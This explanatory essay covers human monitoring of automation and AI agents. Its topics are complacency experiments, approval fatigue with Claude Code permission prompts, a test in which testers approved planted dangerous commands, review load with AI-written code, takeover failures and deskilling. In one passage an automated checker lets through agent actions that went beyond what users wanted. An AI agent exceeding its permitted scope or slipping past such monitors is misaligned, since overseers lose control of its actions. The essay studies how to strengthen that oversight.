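Unlike these people, the participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) were supervising a machine. They were not professional pilots, and they did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker inside a central area and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. If the automation missed a fault, the participant had to notice it.

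There were 16 faults every ten minutes. The automation always dealt with 14 of them (87.5 per cent) for some participants and 9 (56.25 per cent) for others. For another group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants caught only about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, but roughly four-fifths when it varied.

The automation's average reliability across the two constant rates was the same as for the group with the varying rate, so average reliability doesn't explain the difference. Apparently people come to trust a machine that behaves consistently, and keep checking one that doesn't. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they caught most failures whatever the reliability. They had the least to do and did best, so simple boredom can't explain the missed failures.

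The task shares an important feature with the jobs of pilots and plant controllers, who also have other work competing for their attention. But even the better version of the automation missed two faults every ten minutes, a failure rate no airline would accept. The participants also had only a few hours to get to know the automation, while a ship's officer may have used the same navigation system for years.

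### A failure every five and a half years

Suppose an automatic controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and its operator monitors it for 1,800 hours a year. The average time between failures on his shifts is

10,000 / 1,800 ≈ 5.6 years

The operator will meet about seven failures in a 40-year career. If failures come at random, the chance of meeting none in *n* years is e^(−0.18*n*), so about two operators in five will have seen no failure after five years, and about one in six will have seen none after ten. People who watched Mackworth's clock for successive half-hours saw a signal about 240,000 times as often as the operator will meet a failure.

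The operator adjusts his expectations to this. Suppose he also sees an odd reading once a week that turns out to be harmless, perhaps because of a sticky gauge. At 40 hours a week, 10,000 hours is 250 weeks, so he will see 250 harmless readings for each real failure. When a real failure comes, his experience will suggest that it is the gauge again.

He also gets almost no feedback. A day when he checks every reading ends the same way as a day when he checks none, so he can't learn from the result which is better. If he misses a failure, he may never find out, because another safeguard might deal with it. His employer can't judge him from his record either. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study needed 93 planted images per screener for even a moderately reliable score, and this operator would need more than 500 years to see 93 failures.

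*Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews several laboratory experiments in which people who first trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. This supports planting errors or using a simulator, though the experiments lasted hours rather than years.

### The dispute over complacency

If failures are that rare, an operator who checks less often may be neglecting the job or doing it efficiently. Researchers who study complacency disagree about how to tell which.

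Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain people's failure to notice automation errors through attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift their attention from the automation to the manual tasks. They found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone don't prevent it. Each check that an operator skips without a bad result also tends to make the next one easier to skip.

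Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not show that anyone was complacent. Even a person who divides their attention among several gauges in the best possible way will sometimes be looking at one when another moves. To call that person complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

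A simple model illustrates their point. Suppose failures occur at a rate *λ* per hour, each check costs *k*, and an unnoticed failure costs *u* per hour until the next check finds it. With checks every *T* hours, the average cost per hour is *k*/*T* for the checks plus *λuT*/2 for the failures. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k*/*λu*)

Suppose a check costs a dollar of the operator's time and an unnoticed failure costs 20,000 dollars an hour. If the machine fails once every 100 hours, he should check it every six minutes. If engineers improve it so that it fails only once every 10,000 hours, he should check it once an hour. A failure will then go unnoticed for half an hour on average, even though he is checking as often as he should. If a failure does all its damage in the first five minutes, he will nearly always be too late, and telling him to be more careful won't help.

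This objection weakens the evidence from the 1993 experiment but doesn't refute it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did not calculate an ideal rate of checking, so the people who caught only a third of the failures may have been dividing their attention sensibly between three tasks. The group whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks and caught many more failures, so better monitoring was clearly possible. But people have good reason to check a machine more often when its reliability keeps changing.

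In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into something a researcher can measure. An investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a failure because he was complacent, and that he must have been complacent because he missed it. No evidence could disprove this explanation. They also complained that people extend such terms from the laboratory to many other situations without checking that they fit.

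Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended related concepts in 2008 by pointing to the experiments behind them. Complacency can be more than a circular label if someone measures it separately from the missed error, for example by tracking how often an operator looks at the gauge. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much harder to answer when the word appears in an accident report, where there is usually no record of where the pilot looked and nobody has worked out how often he should have checked.

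An employer can act before this dispute is settled. If the operator checks too little for the good of the plant, the employer can give him fewer competing tasks. If he checks as often as is worthwhile and still misses failures, the employer needs an alarm or a machine that fails more slowly.

### Looking without recognising

Eye tracking is also limited because a person can look straight at something and not notice it. Shin (2026) recounts several medical examples in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. In one experiment, researchers put a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules. Eighty-three per cent of the radiologists failed to report the gorilla, and many of those had looked directly at it. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked whether the patient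 had a melanoma.

These doctors missed what they weren't looking for. They were alert, expert and already doing the task themselves, so neither boredom nor trust in a machine explains the result. The crew in Norman's simulator may have overlooked the turned control wheel for the same reason. People monitoring automation are especially prone to this, because they are often told to check something narrow, such as whether the temperature is within limits, but are needed to catch failures that nobody thought to tell them to look for.

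Radiologists can recognise a gorilla when somebody points it out, but other monitors lack the knowledge to recognise an error. An experienced programmer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language may read every line and not see that one deletes the wrong file. An open question such as "Is anything here unusual?" might help the radiologist, but the programmer needs to learn the language or ask someone who knows it.

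### Approving an agent's actions

Developers of AI agents often make the agent ask before it acts. In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks permission before it runs commands or changes files on a user's computer. This seems to avoid the worst of Mackworth's problem. The agent waits for the user's answer, so she doesn't have to stare at a still display for hours, and it can't act while she looks away.

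But checking each request is now a search for a rare target, because nearly all the commands are harmless. The requests arrive while the user is trying to finish something, and approving them is the quickest way to carry on. She may approve dozens or hundreds in a day. An early account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

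By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A 97 per cent approval rate can come from careful review or from none, so it doesn't establish that many people click without reading, though Anthropic may be right that they do. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests deserve a refusal. A user who reads every request with perfect judgement refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. A user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random also approves 970, but catches on average only one of the bad ones. If all 1,000 requests were harmless, the perfect reviewer would approve every one.

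Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. This suggests that users do object when they have something worth reading. But a user can reject a safe plan because she wanted something else, so the contrast with the 3 per cent of requests they rejected may partly reflect how often users have a reason to object.

### What a planted command revealed

Testing whether people check requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

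Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers who met it early in the session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

This is far better evidence than the approval rate, but it comes from the company whose product it supports. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late requests come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

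The testers were also least useful where the automated check failed. It let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those (about 5 per cent). They refused 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15 per cent). The commands that the check missed seem to be hard for people to catch as well, although six refusals is a small number to judge from.

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent looks like a vigilance decrement, but it would also be expected if testers had learned from 50 harmless requests that requests are harmless. Some testers may also have read the command without seeing the danger. To separate these explanations, researchers could record how long each request stayed on the screen and where the tester looked, then show her the same command among a few others and ask which one was dangerous. A tester who approved the command in half a second but now picks it out at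 once wasn't reading, while one who studied it for a minute and still can't pick it out lacks the knowledge. Making dangerous commands more common for some testers would show how much depends on expectation. Counting refusals of safe commands would show whether the testers who caught more dangerous ones were better judges or just refused more of everything.

Software that approves the agent's actions can miss errors too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A checking program can also have a version of the gorilla problem. Shin gave language models descriptions of chest scans that included both a nodule and a life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, one leading model mentioned the life-threatening finding in only 8 per cent of cases, though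 it reported practically all of them when asked for everything significant. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewing the code that agents write

Programmers who don't check each action can still check the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are sensible when the plan and the tests are good, but an agent can depart from its plan, and a test detects only the faults it was written to find.

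In most software companies, a colleague reviews each proposed change, known as a *pull request*, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, management set a target of doubling output with AI. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

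| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than misplaced trust. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, so they approved the extra work with a click or left it to software. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. So reviewers weren't more lenient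 with AI-written code.

Approval without comment is as ambiguous as approval of a command, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. The share of changes the company had to reverse also didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the code had few serious faults. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that take longer to appear, so the results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

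Public software projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors probably account for much of it.

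Both datasets count reviews, not the errors caught. A company could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

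## Whether a monitor can take over when the automation fails

A pilot or plant controller who notices a failure then has to take over while the process is still running. A code reviewer has more time, and can spend an afternoon on a fault in a pull request because the code isn't running yet.

Suppose a ship's autopilot stops working at night in a busy channel and the officer on watch has to steer.

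| Step | What the officer does | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realises that nothing is steering the ship | Attention, or an alarm |
| Rebuild the picture | Works out where the ship is and what nearby vessels are doing | Recent involvement |
| Diagnose | Works out whether the autopilot, the rudder or the position signal has failed | Recent involvement, to know what has just changed, and long experience, to know what it could mean |
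| Choose | Decides whether to slow down, turn or anchor | Long experience |
| Act | Steers by hand without swinging across the channel | Practised skill |

An alarm only helps the monitor notice the failure. To take over, he also needs to know the current situation and have the skill to do the task. On a ship, for example, he must know where the other ships are and be able to steer. He can lose track of the situation within minutes of stopping work on the task, and he can lose the skill over months or years.

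He may also have too little time for all five steps. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has to act quickly can use very little information, because he can't draw on wide knowledge of the plant until he has had time to check and think.

Even noticing a failure may depend on controlling the system by hand. Around 1980, Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better in a system they were controlling by hand than in one they were only monitoring. People who had first practised controlling the system were also better monitors than those who had only monitored it. New staff who never do the task by hand may therefore be worse at monitoring it.

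### Experiments with people out of the loop

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task. Some participants chose every route themselves. Others had help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. Depending on the group, the program recommended a route, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or decided alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

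After the program failed, people who had left the whole decision to it took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. They also lost more situation awareness than people who had kept some control. The participants still took in the basic facts on the screen, but they understood less well what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the information to passively receiving it. Competing work can't explain the result, because the participants had no other task.

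The harm in this experiment was slowness, and a few extra seconds matter a great deal in an aircraft but hardly at all to someone planning tomorrow's deliveries.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for a way of sharing work that would avoid the problem. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Kaber and Endsley divided the task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and compared ten ways of sharing these functions between student and computer. In some trials, the automation handed over to the student at three random moments, for a minute each time. In others, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked the student what was happening and what would happen next.

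Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that during normal running students got through the most work when they made the plans and the computer carried them out. They did less well when they and the computer generated the options together. After failures, however, recovery was worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions. Students had better situation awareness when the computer selected the options, so a person who does less of the work doesn't always know less about it. It matters which part the computer takes, and the best division of work for normal running may be a poor one just after a failure.

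### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020) describe a more general trade-off. The more a machine does, the better and easier the work is while the machine functions, and the worse people perform when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments (Onnasch et al., 2014), each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if the machine did more at one stage of the work, or took over later stages such as choosing and carrying out an action.

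The experiments measured very different things, from reaction times to wrong decisions, so the meta-analysis used only rank order. For each experiment, Onnasch and her co-authors calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, without ties, it compares every pair of designs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If performance gets worse with every increase in automation, τ is −1. If it always gets better, τ is +1.

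| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first result is fairly secure. The other three are weaker. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the situation awareness result barely passed it. Ranks also don't show how large an effect is, so a half-second delay and a crash could both produce a τ of −1.

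The best-known finding of the meta-analysis concerns the boundary between helping someone understand a situation and choosing the action for them. Six experiments compared designs on both sides of that boundary, and their average correlation with performance after failure was −0.90, far stronger than in the whole set. However, only two of the six had measured performance after failure, and both came from overlapping teams that included people who also wrote the meta-analysis. The advice designers can draw from the finding is to let the computer analyse but leave the choice to the person. The boundary may well be real, and the result agrees with what Endsley and Kiris thought about active processing, but two experiments are not much evidence on which to base a cockpit design.

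A designer who accepts the lumberjack effect may still choose more automation. Suppose the extra automation saves a plant 10 dollars an hour but makes each failure 50,000 dollars more expensive. If the automation fails once in 10,000 hours, the extra cost averages 5 dollars an hour and the change is worthwhile. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, the extra cost averages 50 dollars an hour and the plant loses money. When a failure could kill hundreds of people, even a very low failure rate may be too high.

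### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) checked whether the same pattern appeared in four older studies from realistic nuclear control-room simulators.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators had to help when something failed. These conditions should have been ideal for producing out-of-the-loop problems, particularly as the operators weren't used to automation that ran the whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for such problems and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, the pair concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

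They also tried to rank six realistic scenarios from another study by how automated they were. They measured how often and for how long each automatic device was active, and how much the operators did by hand. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. This makes the lumberjack effect hard to apply to a real plant, where dozens of automatic devices start and stop during an ordinary shift.

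The most direct test involved software that guides operators through written procedures. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports how licensed crews performed with different degrees of automation in this software. With more automation, the crews performed no worse after a failure and had better situation awareness, but their workload didn't fall.

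Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the software kept working, so the crews still had whatever help it gave them. More help might well make it easier to deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect would apply only if the software itself stopped working or gave them wrong instructions.

Other differences make the results hard to compare.

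| | Most experiments in the meta-analysis | The nuclear experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | Licensed crews |
| Task | Simplified, and new to the participants | Realistic plant procedures |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Routine performance | Measured | Not measured |
| Situation awareness | Often questions about the current state, or errors that suggested poor awareness | Ratings of how important various readings were |

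Wickens and colleagues objected to that last measure because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought that the study might have had too few crews to reveal a difference in performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the crews' own opinions. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

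Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and saw no logical reason to dismiss results that show no effect. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so nobody can predict an operator's performance in a plant by scaling up results from a simple task. One of the few experiments in the meta-analysis with working professionals, in this case air traffic controllers, supports their doubts, because the degree of automation made no difference to any of the six measures.

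Wickens and colleagues seem right that the nuclear experiment doesn't show what happens when crews lose their automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning's result is relevant to practice, because plant equipment can break while the software that helps the operators keeps working. On this evidence, students tend to recover worse after losing a machine that did most of the work for them. It is unclear how far training and teamwork protect professionals. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) offers a little evidence. Twelve professional pilots in a simulation responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the decision to fire a weapon than when the computer did everything. The task measured alertness, though, rather than recovery from a failure.

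Experiments may also make takeover look easier than it is on the job. Researchers often present several failures in one session to collect enough data, and Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that people detect later failures better than the first. For a plant controller who sees a failure every few years, each one is much like the first.

### Reaching the wheel and controlling the car

Researchers have measured takeover most often in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, an automated car asks the driver to take over because of an obstacle or the end of a lane, and researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers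 took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were quicker if the situation was urgent or they had already taken over earlier in the experiment.

At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. But a driver who has grabbed the wheel may still be working out what is around him. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their lane position after the automation switched off. At the same speed, a car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. The drivers steered less steadily during this period than they did later, though they weren't necessarily in danger throughout.

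A short takeover time can be a bad sign. A driver who swerves within a second of seeing an obstacle may hit another car, while one who spends three seconds checking his mirrors before changing lanes is slower but may have driven better. An adequate test must therefore measure how well the driver handled the car as well as how soon he touched the controls.

The car in these experiments usually warns the driver when he needs to take over. A car that requires constant supervision may instead miss an obstacle without giving any warning, so the driver has to notice the failure himself before he can begin to take over, though he is supposed to be watching already. Engineers also design more advanced systems that let him read or work until the car warns him, but he then has more to catch up on because he hasn't been watching the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*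 (2014), a review of earlier research, found that people who did other things in an automated car had worse situation awareness than people driving manually. Waymo avoids the handover by running cars without a human driver.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes in its 2012 final report.

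The captain had left the cockpit to rest shortly after two o'clock Universal Time, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet. The probes that measure airspeed then gave contradictory readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked them. The autopilot can't fly safely on such readings, so it switched itself off.

| Time | Since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The co-pilot at the controls said he had them and raised the nose. |
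| 2:10:16 | 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot kept pulling the nose up. |
| About 2:11:10 | Just over a minute | The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. |
| About 2:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain came back. Around this time the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. |
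| 2:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but this pilot mostly held it up.

In the BEA's account, the crew noticed at once that the autopilot had gone, and within 11 seconds they had correctly identified the missing information. The flying pilot had his hand on the control almost immediately. This was a fast takeover by the standards of a driving simulator, and it doesn't fit the usual picture of a bored monitor who misses a failure. The crew failed at diagnosis, choice and action. They never connected the lost speeds with the procedure for flying without them, and they never recognised the stall.

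Automation explains part of this. The autopilot had been flying the aircraft, and it disconnected suddenly at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently and has less margin for error. When the speed readings failed, the flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling or the procedure for unreliable speed readings at high altitude. Pilots leave high-altitude cruising to the autopilot, so the co-pilots had had little chance to learn on ordinary flights.

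Being out of the loop doesn't explain the ice or the behaviour of the stall warning. When the recorded speed dropped below 60 knots, the warning system rejected its own measurements and the warning stopped. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. The co-pilots also coordinated badly, and the captain returned to a cockpit where nobody could tell him what was happening. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so being out of the loop can't be enough to cause such a crash.

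The accident also complicates the argument about the nuclear valve. The autopilot shut off as its designers intended when the sensors failed, so the crew lost their automation at the same moment as the information they needed to replace it. A student who loses a route-planning program still has a correct map, but the crew of Air France 447 had to work out which instruments to believe. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed in 2024 that researchers should study failures like the one on Flight 447 separately from experiments in which a program simply stops working.

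### What pilots forget

One crew's crash doesn't show how well pilots in general keep their skills. To study this, Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

The pilots were still mostly good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles. Without a moving map, some lost track of where they were. They also struggled to decide which navigation step came next and to recognise that an instrument had failed.

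This suggests that "manual skill" is a misleading name for what a monitor needs. A pilot who lands by hand every week might land smoothly, but if he always follows a computer-generated route, he gets no practice at working out his position. Practice periods therefore have to include navigation and fault-finding as well as control of the aircraft.

Pilots whose minds wandered more to unrelated matters while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep the skills better if they stay mentally engaged in supervision. If that is right, a monitor who keeps working out where the aircraft should be has an advantage over one who waits for an alarm. But the finding is only a correlation, and pilots who are weak at navigation may daydream more because they have trouble following what the automation is doing.

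The study tested only 16 pilots and had no record of how they had performed years earlier, so it can't show how much skill they lost to automation. Some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map. All of them had also learned to fly before spending years with automation, so their skill at flying by hand doesn't show that a new pilot would acquire the same skill in a highly automated cockpit.

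### Doctors who never stopped doing the task

The clearest figures on deskilling in medicine come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals measure a doctor's *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals now use AI that marks possible growths on the video as the doctor works.

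*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the centres used AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

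| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Had it stayed at 28.4 per cent, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, instead of 145. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

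The study was observational, though, so something else could have changed at the same time. It included 1,382 examinations from the later period and 795 from the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with AI, in the last row of the table, was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, even though randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried, either of which would have lowered both rates. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would help to separate these explanations.

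Three months is also a short time for a doctor to forget what he learned in 2,000 procedures. He may still be able to spot adenomas but search less hard because he is used to AI pointing them out. A reminder might then restore his performance quickly, while a real loss of skill would take practice to repair. Until he recovers, either problem would make him more likely to miss adenomas when he works without AI. Researchers could tell the two problems apart by taking the AI away for several weeks and measuring how fast the detection rate recovered.

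If AI did cause the fall, that counts against the claim that collaboration keeps people in practice, because these doctors weren't just monitoring. They guided the camera, looked at every image, judged each growth and decided what to remove. But the computer helped them search, and they apparently searched worse without it. The pilots in the 747 simulator also had trouble with thinking that automation usually did for them. Most still controlled the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised, so disuse doesn't seem to harm every skill equally.

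A person who shares a task with automation will probably keep the skills he still uses without help, but he may lose the others even if he stays busy at the same workplace. This favours systems that wait until the person has done his part. A fighter aircraft that pulls up automatically only at the last moment leaves the pilot to avoid the ground himself in ordinary flying. A colonoscopy system could likewise wait until the doctor had examined a section of bowel before showing what he had missed. He would get practice and immediate feedback, though some examinations would take longer. To find out whether this preserves skill, a hospital would have to try it and measure how well its doctors do without the computer.

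## Whether a less accurate person improves a more accurate machine

A monitor who is alert, well practised and in no hurry can still make things worse by overruling a machine that is right. Bainbridge thought checking was impossible for someone whose judgement is weaker than the machine's. In the earlier invented example, the doctor disagrees with the program in 18 or 19 cases. She is right in only about 4 of them, and she can't tell which ones.

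If a doctor knows only how accurate she and the program are overall, Bainbridge's claim holds up well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule for combining two judges' answers generally can't be more accurate than both judges if it uses only their overall accuracy. The doctor should then accept the program's answer unless something about a particular scan suggests that the program is wrong.

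### How often a monitor can afford to be wrong

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. Its monitor corrects 40 per cent of these errors, or 80 cases. She wrongly overrules only 1 per cent of the machine's correct decisions, but there are 9,800 of those, so she adds 98 errors. Her monitoring therefore raises the total from 200 errors to 218.

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrules. In *n* cases, she removes *n* × *e* × *d* errors and adds *n* × (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. Dividing both by *n* shows that she reduces the number of errors only if

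*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, the left side is 0.008 and the right side is 0.0098. If engineers reduce the machine's errors to 50, the left side falls to 0.002 while the right side barely changes.

| In 10,000 cases | Machine makes 200 errors | Machine makes 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 80 | 20 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 98 | 99.5 |
| Change in the number of errors | 18 more | 79.5 more |
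| Change in cost, if a missed machine error costs 10 and a wrong override costs 1 | 702 less | 100.5 less |

She is as good at her job as before, but she now does more than four times as much damage. The last row shows how much depends on what the errors cost. If a missed error is *w* times as costly as a wrong override, she is worth having whenever

*w* × *e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *w* at 10, she reduces the weighted total of errors as long as the machine makes at least about 25 errors in 10,000 cases. That weight might be reasonable if the machine's errors are missed tumours and her wrong overrides only send healthy patients for another test. But if she overrules the machine when it has correctly found a tumour, she causes a missed tumour, which should also count as ten.

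She could also do better, without becoming a better judge, by overruling the machine only when she is much surer. In the terms used for Mackworth's clock, *d* is her hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate, so 40 per cent and 1 per cent give a sensitivity *d*′ of about 2.1. At the same sensitivity, a stricter standard would let her correct about 20 per cent of the machine's errors and spoil about 0.18 per cent of its correct decisions. If the machine made 200 errors, she would then save 40 cases and lose 17. If it made 50, she would do best with an even stricter standard, saving about three cases and losing one or two.

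So a less accurate person can help if she rarely intervenes. But she would then let four out of five errors through, and an employer who looked only at the errors she missed would probably tell her to intervene more.

### When a weaker judge can check a stronger one

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but most could confirm with pencil and paper that 89 × 97 does. A ward manager who couldn't write a rota for 40 nurses can still see that the computer's rota puts one nurse on two wards on Tuesday night. She can't tell as easily whether a fairer rota exists, so she can catch some of the program's errors but not others.

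Some researchers try to make checking easier by having two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which such debates raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. The debaters had information the judges lacked. Kenton and colleagues found that the benefit shrank or disappeared in other settings.

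A person may also have information the machine lacks. Suppose a program concludes from a patient's blood tests that her medicine isn't working and recommends a higher dose, but she has told her doctor that she stopped taking the tablets a week ago. The doctor can safely overrule the program even if it interprets blood tests better than he does. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but it is no use if he has just broken his leg and the formula doesn't include this.

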